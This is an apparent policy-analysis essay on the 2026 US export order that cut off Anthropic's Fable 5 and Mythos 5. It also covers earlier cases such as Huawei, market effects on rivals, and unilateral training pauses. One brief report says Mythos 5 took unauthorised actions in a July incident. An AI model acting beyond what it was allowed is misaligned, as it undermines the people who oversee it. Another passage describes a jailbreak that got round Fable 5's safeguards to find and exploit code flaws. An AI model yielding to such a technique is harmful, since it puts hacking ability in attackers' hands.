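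Expecting to lose access can matter more than losing it. Suppose investors believe there is a 20% chance of a permanent withdrawal, and this raises the laboratory's expected sales by $50 million a year. The laboratory can raise money on that basis before any customer has switched. Customers may also start paying a second supplier in case they lose access.

This is most likely if the government has shown that it can and will cut off access again, and if customers would need a long time to change suppliers in an emergency. A single interruption that everyone regards as a mistake should have much less effect. The company that withdraws can likewise absorb a few weeks of lost sales, but it may find it harder to pay for its next data centre if investors expect it to lose its foreign markets for good.

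### Google, Huawei and HarmonyOS

The closest earlier case began in May 2019, when BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei was then the world's second-largest smartphone maker, and its phones ran on Google's Android. Within days, Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei models. A temporary licence let Google keep updating older models until August 2020.

Anyone can use the basic Android operating system, but a phone maker needs permission to include Google's app store, maps and other services. Huawei therefore kept the system but lost the services. This hardly mattered in China, where the government had blocked Google for years and people already used Chinese app stores. Overseas, however, Huawei's phone sales fell by 40% in a month, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2019. Huawei still sold more phones in 2019 than in 2018, because Chinese customers bought so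 many more.

The listing legally bound every American supplier, not only Google. But no other American company offered phone makers a comparable set of services, since Apple keeps its system for its own phones, so Huawei had to build a replacement or do without.

Google seems to have lost little. Most people outside China who gave up on Huawei bought phones from Samsung, Xiaomi or other companies that still used Google's services. Hardly any of them moved to a different operating system, so Google lost almost no users there to Huawei's replacement. Samsung and Xiaomi, neither of them American, gained the most.

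Huawei's replacement for Android was HarmonyOS. The company had said in March 2019, two months before the listing, that it had its own system ready in case it lost access to Android. It presented HarmonyOS that August but did not put it on phones until June 2021, and those phones could still run Android apps. In late 2024 it released a version that contains no Android code and runs only apps written for it. Jin and colleagues say that OpenHarmony, the open-source version, made Huawei less dependent on Google and gave other companies a system to build on.

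In early 2024 HarmonyOS ran on about 17% of the smartphones sold in China, slightly more than Apple's system, according to the research company Counterpoint. Its share of world sales was about 4%. China accounts for a little under a quarter of world sales, so almost all HarmonyOS phones were sold there. After nearly five years, Huawei's system had succeeded only in the one large market where Google's services had been missing all along.

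HarmonyOS's market share has depended heavily on how many phones Huawei could make, as well as on the loss of Google. From September 2020, American rules also stopped TSMC from making Huawei's processors. Huawei's phone sales then collapsed in China too, and they recovered only after August 2023, when it released a phone with a processor made by SMIC.

Huawei's accounts also show that a company can lose sales without cutting its research. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, but its research spending rose slightly, to about 143 billion yuan. A large company that believes its survival is at stake can protect its research for some years, but a start-up that depends on investors' money might not be able to.

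Like Google, American AI companies do not officially sell their models in China, so Chinese developers were already serving most ordinary customers there. But a foreign customer who loses one American model can usually switch to another, and switching takes much less work than building an operating system and persuading thousands of companies to rewrite their apps. AI customers should therefore switch sooner than phone users did and find it easier to switch back.

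### A company that slows down by choice

A company can also fall behind its rivals by choosing to hold back. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models after finding that its forthcoming Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that this followed two incidents in July, and that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of them.

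On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model, from November to January. Pretraining, the first stage of training, usually takes most of the compute. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

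*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect is far smaller. Its model of AI progress implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

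The difference arises mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. A six-week wait before training can therefore set research back by much less than six weeks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training run would have taken 13 weeks and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every six months. After a six-week wait, the same result takes about 11 weeks of training, so the model is finished four weeks late instead of six. During those four weeks, the company's researchers have to work with its previous model. If the new one would have made their research 10% faster, they lose about two and a half days of progress.

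A delay that recurs with every model has a larger effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI automates more of its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

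### What the estimate assumes about rivals

These forecasts concern a leading laboratory. Amodei wants the law to require longer waiting periods, and the example Lifland links to for them includes a "leading lab" in the United States and a Chinese competitor. A delay at the leading lab postpones a dangerous capability for the world only if nobody else reaches it first.

Suppose the company closest to a new capability pauses and its nearest rival carries on as before. The capability then arrives later by either the company's lead over that rival or the time it loses to the pause, whichever is shorter. A leader that is 25 days ahead and loses 42 days delays the capability by 25 days and gives up first place. If the pausing company was not in the lead, its pause does not delay the capability.

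In the critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it most needs one. With a lead that short, rivals would cancel out much of the effect of a long pause. They matter less for a loss of two or three days, because even a one-week lead is longer. The estimate for Anthropic's delay is small mainly because Anthropic's own research continued, and it would not be much larger if OpenAI had also promised to wait.

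The estimate may leave out other things Anthropic did. One reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow it down more than a late training run. Another reader asked whether the pause was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining might spend the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, even two days would be too high. A third replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

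The delay could also slow foreign laboratories. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and less valuable technology to steal. But this argument is about a slowdown across the American industry. If Anthropic's next model alone were late, Chinese developers could distil from its American rivals' models instead. Better protection for Anthropic's weights would help regardless of what its rivals did, because a thief cannot get those weights from anyone else.

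Amodei and the AI Futures Project may both be right, because they measure different things. A company can lose customers if its model arrives weeks late, even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report quoted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially because Amodei proposed legislation in the same essay that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

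### Would rivals follow?

The calculations above also assume that rivals do not react. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that they do, and that careful companies can lead others to be more careful. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If this is right, a company that shows restraint can attract talent even while it loses sales.

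Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks a leader has more influence on its rivals' safety practices. He has an obvious interest in believing this. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by competing for the lead, Anthropic also pushes others to race.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against companies stopping on their own with no plan for what happens if their rivals race on. Alexander wants careful companies to save any lead they have for safety research at the last possible moment, when their AI systems can help most. A company that stops early uses up its lead while those systems are weaker, and it may have none left when the danger is greatest. A delay that sets a company back two or three days uses up very little of its lead, so the argument applies much more strongly to an indefinite halt than to what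 Anthropic did.

Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a pause can be conditional. The company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes the research if its rivals do not follow. It can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

Irving admits that such a plan has a weakness, because a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following. The events of August show how hard that would be. Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced one. The timing suggests that Anthropic was following OpenAI, but Anthropic gave its own July incidents as the reason, and its pause may have begun before OpenAI's announcement.

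## What changed when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. OpenAI and Google kept their existing models on sale. The day after the withdrawal, the Chinese company Zhipu released a strong new model, and by 22 June its share price had more than doubled. Some commentators concluded that the order had given China an advantage, but much of what they cited had begun before the order.

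### From launch to return

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Chow (2026) explains in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that they had similar foundations but different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had restrictions on sensitive questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix software flaws.

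Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. Anthropic took both models offline the same evening. The order did not affect its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

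Anthropic's staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees but kept Fable 5 restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The approved organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly because Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

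### The dispute over the safeguards

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

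David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller version of the government's case, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

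Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

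Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models on the same task. Three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese open-weight model, so if Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese intelligence agency could already have done everything in the Amazon report with a free download. Commey's model of withholding implies that a restriction does little against a state in that position.

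However, the tests cover only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, limited by safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would give access to many of those abilities. Officials may have worried that the Amazon technique was a step towards one. Lutnick did not explain the concern in detail in his letter, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

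More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. An article from CEPA argued that the government had overstated the added risk and that the ban did nothing about the real weaknesses in commercial software. The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

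Some people also suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This fits retaliation, but it also fits Sacks's claim that the problem was how Anthropic had responded.

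### Why Americans lost access too

The order depended on a user's nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. An internet address can suggest which country someone is in, but not their nationality. Blocking users outside the United States would have been easy but insufficient, because a French engineer in Chicago would still have had access. Many customers also use the models through software built by their employer or another company, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

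The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking passports. It could have asked users to declare their nationality, but it would have risked criminal penalties if some of them lied. A complete shutdown also gave American customers a reason to complain, and Andrew Reddie, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that it may have served a political purpose (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

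The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by listing organisations instead of nationalities. A company on the list could let all its staff use Mythos 5, regardless of nationality. This is practical for a limited number of large partners, but not for a product that anyone can sign up for.

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access until the same exemption restored it. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could have left some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards without access to the model.

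The June 2026 shutdown is an unusual test of what happens when a country restricts foreign access. Nvidia kept its American customers when it lost Chinese ones, but Anthropic could no longer offer its best product at home either. The Americans who lost access were probably less likely than foreigners to turn to a Chinese supplier.

### A new use of export law

No government had applied export controls to a specific AI model before, according to Chow. Bullock (2026) read the letter and confirmed in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* that it was an is-informed letter, the type BIS had used to restrict Nvidia's chips. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

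Of the three things Rozenshtein says the government might have meant to control, the model's weights fit the law best. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff.

The government could also have meant to control dangerous answers. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled products, which could include instructions for making hacking software. That would justify blocking particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were reliable enough.

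The last possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export, which would contradict BIS's earlier advice on remote software. If the law already covered remote access, the House of Representatives probably would not have needed to pass its bill on the subject in January 2026. Reddie describes the difficulty as one of "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

Four members of Congress from both parties put some of these questions to Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the 2018 law requires it to do before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether their developers would receive similar letters.

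Lifting the controls ended the shutdown but did not settle what the government is allowed to do. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Lutnick had written on 26 June that he reserved "the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements". One of the four members, the Democrat Ted Lieu, later complained that Washington had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He and a Republican colleague have introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down or switch off their most powerful models.

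This uncertainty could matter more to foreign buyers than the lost weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about the government's willingness to intervene.

### What customers could use instead

Anthropic said that Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But few of them can have come to depend on it, because it had been out for only three days. Most could go back to whatever they were using on 8 June, often an older Anthropic model.

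Test results also suggest that many customers had a good reason to stay with Anthropic, because the best replacement for Fable 5 on one test was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. The test, AA-Briefcase from Artificial Analysis, rates models on business documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for Zhipu's new GLM-5.2. If these scores follow the usual chess rating scale, Fable 5's work would beat GLM-5.2's in about 86% of comparisons, and Opus 4.8's would do so in about 63%.

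GLM-5.2 was much cheaper, though. Tom's Hardware gives these prices in dollars for each million tokens.

| Model | Text the user sends | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 |

On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 cost an average of $31 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $2.40. But the withdrawal removed the best and most expensive option, which customers who cared mainly about price were probably not using. Fable 5's users therefore had the least reason to choose a cheap substitute.

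OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini models were also available throughout. Only the companies' own records could show how many customers each gained, so outsiders can't calculate the diversion ratio.

OpenAI also faced some government pressure. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and told officials that such reviews were not sustainable.

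Only the first two weeks are therefore a clean example of one company withdrawing models while its rivals carried on. After that, Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding back their newest models at the government's insistence. Foreign customers could still use GPT-5.5, but they had more reason to think the problem affected American AI companies in general.

### GLM-5.2 and Zhipu's shares

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the order. In its launch message, Zhipu said that cutting-edge intelligence should not "be withdrawn at any time" (Invezz, 2026). Its founder, Tang Jie, called the restrictions "deeply regrettable" and emphasized the new model's openness (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*).

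The order cannot have caused Zhipu to develop GLM-5.2, because nobody can train and test a model of that size overnight. At most, it led Zhipu to bring the launch forward or rewrite the announcement. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that Zhipu released the model to its subscribers first and promised the weights for later in the week. That might be a sign of haste, but developers often release models in stages.

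Zhipu's share price is harder to interpret. It rose by 32.8% on Monday 15 June, to HK$1,457, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Shen that the market had "immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created".

Economists would normally examine such a claim with an event study, which compares prices just before and after the news. But Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic early on Saturday morning Hong Kong time, when the stock market was closed, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 before trading resumed. Monday's price was the first to reflect either event, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Changes in the share prices of other Chinese AI developers that Monday could help separate the two effects, since the order could have benefited those companies too, while GLM-5.2 was good news mainly for Zhipu.

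The rally was also well under way before the order. Monday's figures imply a price of about HK$1,097 on the previous Friday, more than nine times what investors had paid when Zhipu listed in January.

Most of the later rise was less directly connected with Anthropic. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$2,410 on 22 June, after touching HK$2,980, which took the company's value past HK$1 trillion ($128 billion). Only about a quarter of the rise from HK$1,097 came on 15 June. Chang and Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion* connects the jump on 22 June with a ranking that placed GLM-5.2 second in the world at building web pages, behind Fable 5. Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) also attributes the rally to the model.

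That second place may have looked more valuable while Fable 5, the only better model, was offline. Investors may also have become more confident as the shutdown went on. The order probably added to Zhipu's share price, but there is no good way to estimate how much.

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use models from many companies with a single account, publishes weekly counts of the tokens each model processes. Chinese models have led American ones every week since the spring, so their lead began before the withdrawal, although later headlines could give the impression that the withdrawal caused it.

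Chinese models took the lead over US models in call volume on OpenRouter before the order. The week of 7 to 13 September was their 20th in the lead, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so their first ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before Anthropic received the letter. Their 30th week ended on 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That implies the same first week.

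The lead in usage had already changed hands more than once that spring. Lv (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* that Chinese models had been ahead for three weeks by 22 March. American models retook the lead in the week of 13 to 19 April, with 4.9 trillion tokens against 4.4 trillion for Chinese models, according to Coinlive.

The order could still have widened the lead. Digital Today reported that total usage rose from 44.6 trillion to 47.1 trillion tokens in the week that ended on 15 June. That increase of about 6% was roughly half the average weekly growth since mid-April, but the order affected only the last few days of that week. A proper test would compare each model's usage before, during and after the withdrawal. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of losing Fable 5 from those of GLM-5.2's arrival.

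### How far to trust the usage figures

The country totals have a flaw that is clear in the October figures. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that in the week of 5 to 11 October, total usage rose by 3.61%, usage of Chinese models by 50.96% and usage of American models by 17.1%. These rates cannot all describe the whole platform. They imply that the total rose by about 6 trillion tokens while Chinese models gained 29 trillion and American models nearly 3 trillion, so all other usage would have had to fall by 26 trillion tokens, or 28%, in a single week.

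The likely explanation is that the country totals include only the nine most-used models. Lv's March figures were calculated that way, and the October figures fit the same method. The five leading Chinese models processed 81.8 trillion of the 86.7 trillion tokens credited to China. This leaves 4.9 trillion for a sixth, which would put it in ninth place, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with 5.0 trillion. When a model enters the top nine, all its tokens are added to its country's total at once, so the total can jump even if the model's use has grown only slightly.

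The table shows how much usage the country totals leave out, in trillions of tokens a week.

| Week ending | All models | Chinese total | American total | In neither total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44.0 |
| 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66.3 |
| 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 |

Chinese models were probably ahead in September, since American models could have led only if they had nearly all the usage outside the top nine. By late November, the leading Chinese models alone had 53% of all usage. But the published totals exaggerate the Chinese lead if American usage is spread over many models and Chinese usage is concentrated in a few.

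Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. About 90% of the tokens processed by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash are "cache reads", meaning text the system has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. DeepSeek charges about 0.6 cents per million tokens for these. The model processed about a trillion tokens in its first 24 hours in September, so the cached part would have brought in about $5,400. At Fable 5's June price, 540 million tokens of ordinary input would have brought in the same amount.

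Revenue per token on OpenRouter fell by about 60% as Chinese models spread, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026). Developers of open-weight models may not receive even this revenue. Tunguz (2026) reported in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, last updated in July, that these models made up 69.1% of the usage that OpenRouter attributes to named models.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. It excludes requests sent directly to Anthropic or OpenAI or through a large cloud provider, as well as consumer apps. Its users have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change models more readily than other customers. A large bank with a long contract could respond differently to a cutoff.

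Companies that moved to Chinese models in these months mostly cited cost. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money. Coinbase and Shopify also used Chinese models to cut costs. An analyst at the bank UBS told Yicai Global that adoption sped up noticeably from May to June. Part of that period falls after the order, so worries about access may have contributed, but low prices had already been attracting customers for months.

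### Did any laboratory's research change?

Most of the evidence so far concerns customers and investors. For research to speed up, a foreign laboratory would have to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as start a larger training run.

Any effect of the order on foreign research is more likely to appear in models from late 2026 onwards, because large models take months to plan and train. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, but work on it had almost certainly begun before 12 June, so its release cannot show whether the order sped up research. Changes in hiring could appear sooner, though companies often keep their recruitment and training plans private.

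Of the possible links between the order and faster foreign research, Zhipu's finances are the clearest. The company raised $558 million when it listed in January, and after the rally it was considering raising several billion dollars more, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge*. At the 22 June closing price, selling new shares would have raised 2.2 times as much as selling the same number at the price before the order. That could pay for a good deal of research at a laboratory that was losing money.

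But the rally also had other causes, and a higher share price does not solve the problems with distillation and rented chips that reportedly delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

The withdrawal may even have slowed some Chinese research slightly. If Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as US agencies allege, the withdrawal interrupted its access to that data for almost three weeks, shortly before K3 came out. Any delay was probably short, because Moonshot could have collected what it needed before or after those weeks, or used another model in the meantime.

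Anthropic probably lost some research capacity too. When the controls were lifted, perhaps in exchange, it promised the government earlier access to new models, technical staff to help with testing and a significant amount of computing power. Before the launch, it had already moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. These commitments will last longer than the shutdown did, and they leave fewer people and chips for other work. If OpenAI and Google do not make similar commitments, they gain on Anthropic, and so do Chinese laboratories.

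Anthropic's ability to raise money does not seem to have suffered much. It had confidentially filed to go public before the order, and its shares were trading by November. In September it released an improved version, Fable 5.1.

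## How have other governments responded to the risk of being cut off?

The June 2026 order showed governments without a frontier laboratory that Washington could end their access to a model in a single evening. European leaders protested, though many governments were already paying for their own AI programmes. China has frontier laboratories, but it too has begun to plan limits on what foreigners can get from them. These limits would most affect countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models as a backup in case of another American cutoff.

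### What European leaders said

The day after the order, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the mood as a "wake-up call". France's AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, warned of an American "kill switch" and called for a response, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

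Five days after the cutoff, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026), they discussed giving allies the status of "trusted partners" so that those allies could keep using Anthropic's models. But the organisations that Washington approved on 26 June were all American.

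If allies got a reliable guarantee of access, they would have less reason to spend money on replacements. But such guarantees tend to come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect other countries to face similar demands. They also note that a June 2026 executive order set up a permanent process for reviewing frontier models before release, so foreign buyers have reason to expect more interruptions.

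### Programmes that began before the order

Most of the large national AI programmes began before the order. The table gives their starting dates and separates money already invested from money only planned or promised. The figures for the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the EU come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Programme | Began | Money | Models or data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2023 | About $148 billion reportedly invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon open-weight models; a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus planned |
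| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | 2025 | Over $100 billion planned | Arabic-language models; 2,200 megawatts of data centres planned |
| European Union (InvestAI) | 2025 | Target of €200 billion | Four or five data centres planned, with about 100,000 AI chips each |
| India (IndiaAI Mission) | 2024 | About $1.25 billion approved | Sarvam's models in Indian languages, used in health and education |
| Britain (Sovereign AI Unit) | 2025 | Up to £500 million promised | Support for British AI companies and research |

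Only the Emirati figure counts money already invested, and it includes investments in other countries. South Korea also started early, choosing five teams in August 2025 to train Korean models. That October, Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Japan is paying for a few domestic models and some compute to fall back on. Japan and the Emirates together account for over two-thirds of the investment counted in an index of national programmes that the think tank CNAS published in April 2026.

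European interest in large data centres was also strong well before the order. By mid-2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had received 76 proposals for the four or five sites it planned to support.

It is too early to judge the order's effect by what governments have built. Power and cooling for a large data centre can take years to arrange, so a project approved in July 2026 could not have trained a frontier model by December. Budget increases for 2027 would be better evidence of a reaction, if they exceeded what governments had already planned.

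Most of these programmes also leave countries dependent on American technology. In the CNAS index, about 70% of projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that moves its work from an American cloud service to a national data centre full of Nvidia chips no longer risks the cloud company cutting it off, but it still needs American permission to buy the next generation of chips.

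### Training a frontier model is out of reach

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and by April 2026 they had produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. The United Arab Emirates had none in the top fifty, despite investing $148 billion in AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. It would need 130 to 180 megawatts of power, so Saudi Arabia's planned 2,200 megawatts could power 12 to 17 such clusters. The EU's plan for five sites would give it about 500,000 chips in total, slightly fewer than Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI already has at a single American site. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

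A single frontier model may cost $1 billion to $3 billion to develop by late 2027, so Britain's whole £500 million would not pay for one. Researchers account for between a quarter and a half of development costs, and the most experienced mostly work for the leading laboratories. The French council wants Europe to keep its researchers. According to Stanford University's AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in 2025 alone. The fall came before the order, so it must have other causes.

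The cost of matching an existing model falls quickly, because better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a frontier model costs $400 million to train today. In two years, a country could train an equally good one for about $50 million, even if chips were no cheaper. But if frontier training costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the leaders will be spending about $2.3 billion on each new model by then. The country could afford to stay about two years behind, but catching up would cost about 46 times as much.

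### Running a model is much cheaper

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a state between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open-weight or licensed models for its government and essential services. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. Testing models independently and training people to operate them would cost tens of millions a year.

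Their estimate for a 100,000-chip cluster works out to $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including buildings and other equipment. At that price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A government with $100 million could run 30 to 50 copies of the model, before paying for staff and electricity. These chips would probably be American too, but they would keep working if the United States stopped selling more of them.

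This would protect a hospital or tax office from losing its AI overnight. It would be less useful against hackers, because foreign attackers might have better models than the defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski call a model that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity". Defenders don't need the best model for much of their work, such as reading logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, but they may need it to find unknown flaws before attackers do.

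The response outside China has therefore mostly increased effort and self-reliance, and there is little sign so far that it has sped up frontier research. A ministry that adapts Kimi K3 and publishes the result may even help Moonshot more than it helps any laboratory in its own country.

### China considers limits of its own

On 8 July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing restrictions on foreign access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The commerce ministry reportedly led the meetings, which Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources. Two said the talks covered both closed and open models, though any limits might apply only to future ones. One said officials had also discussed treating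 leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

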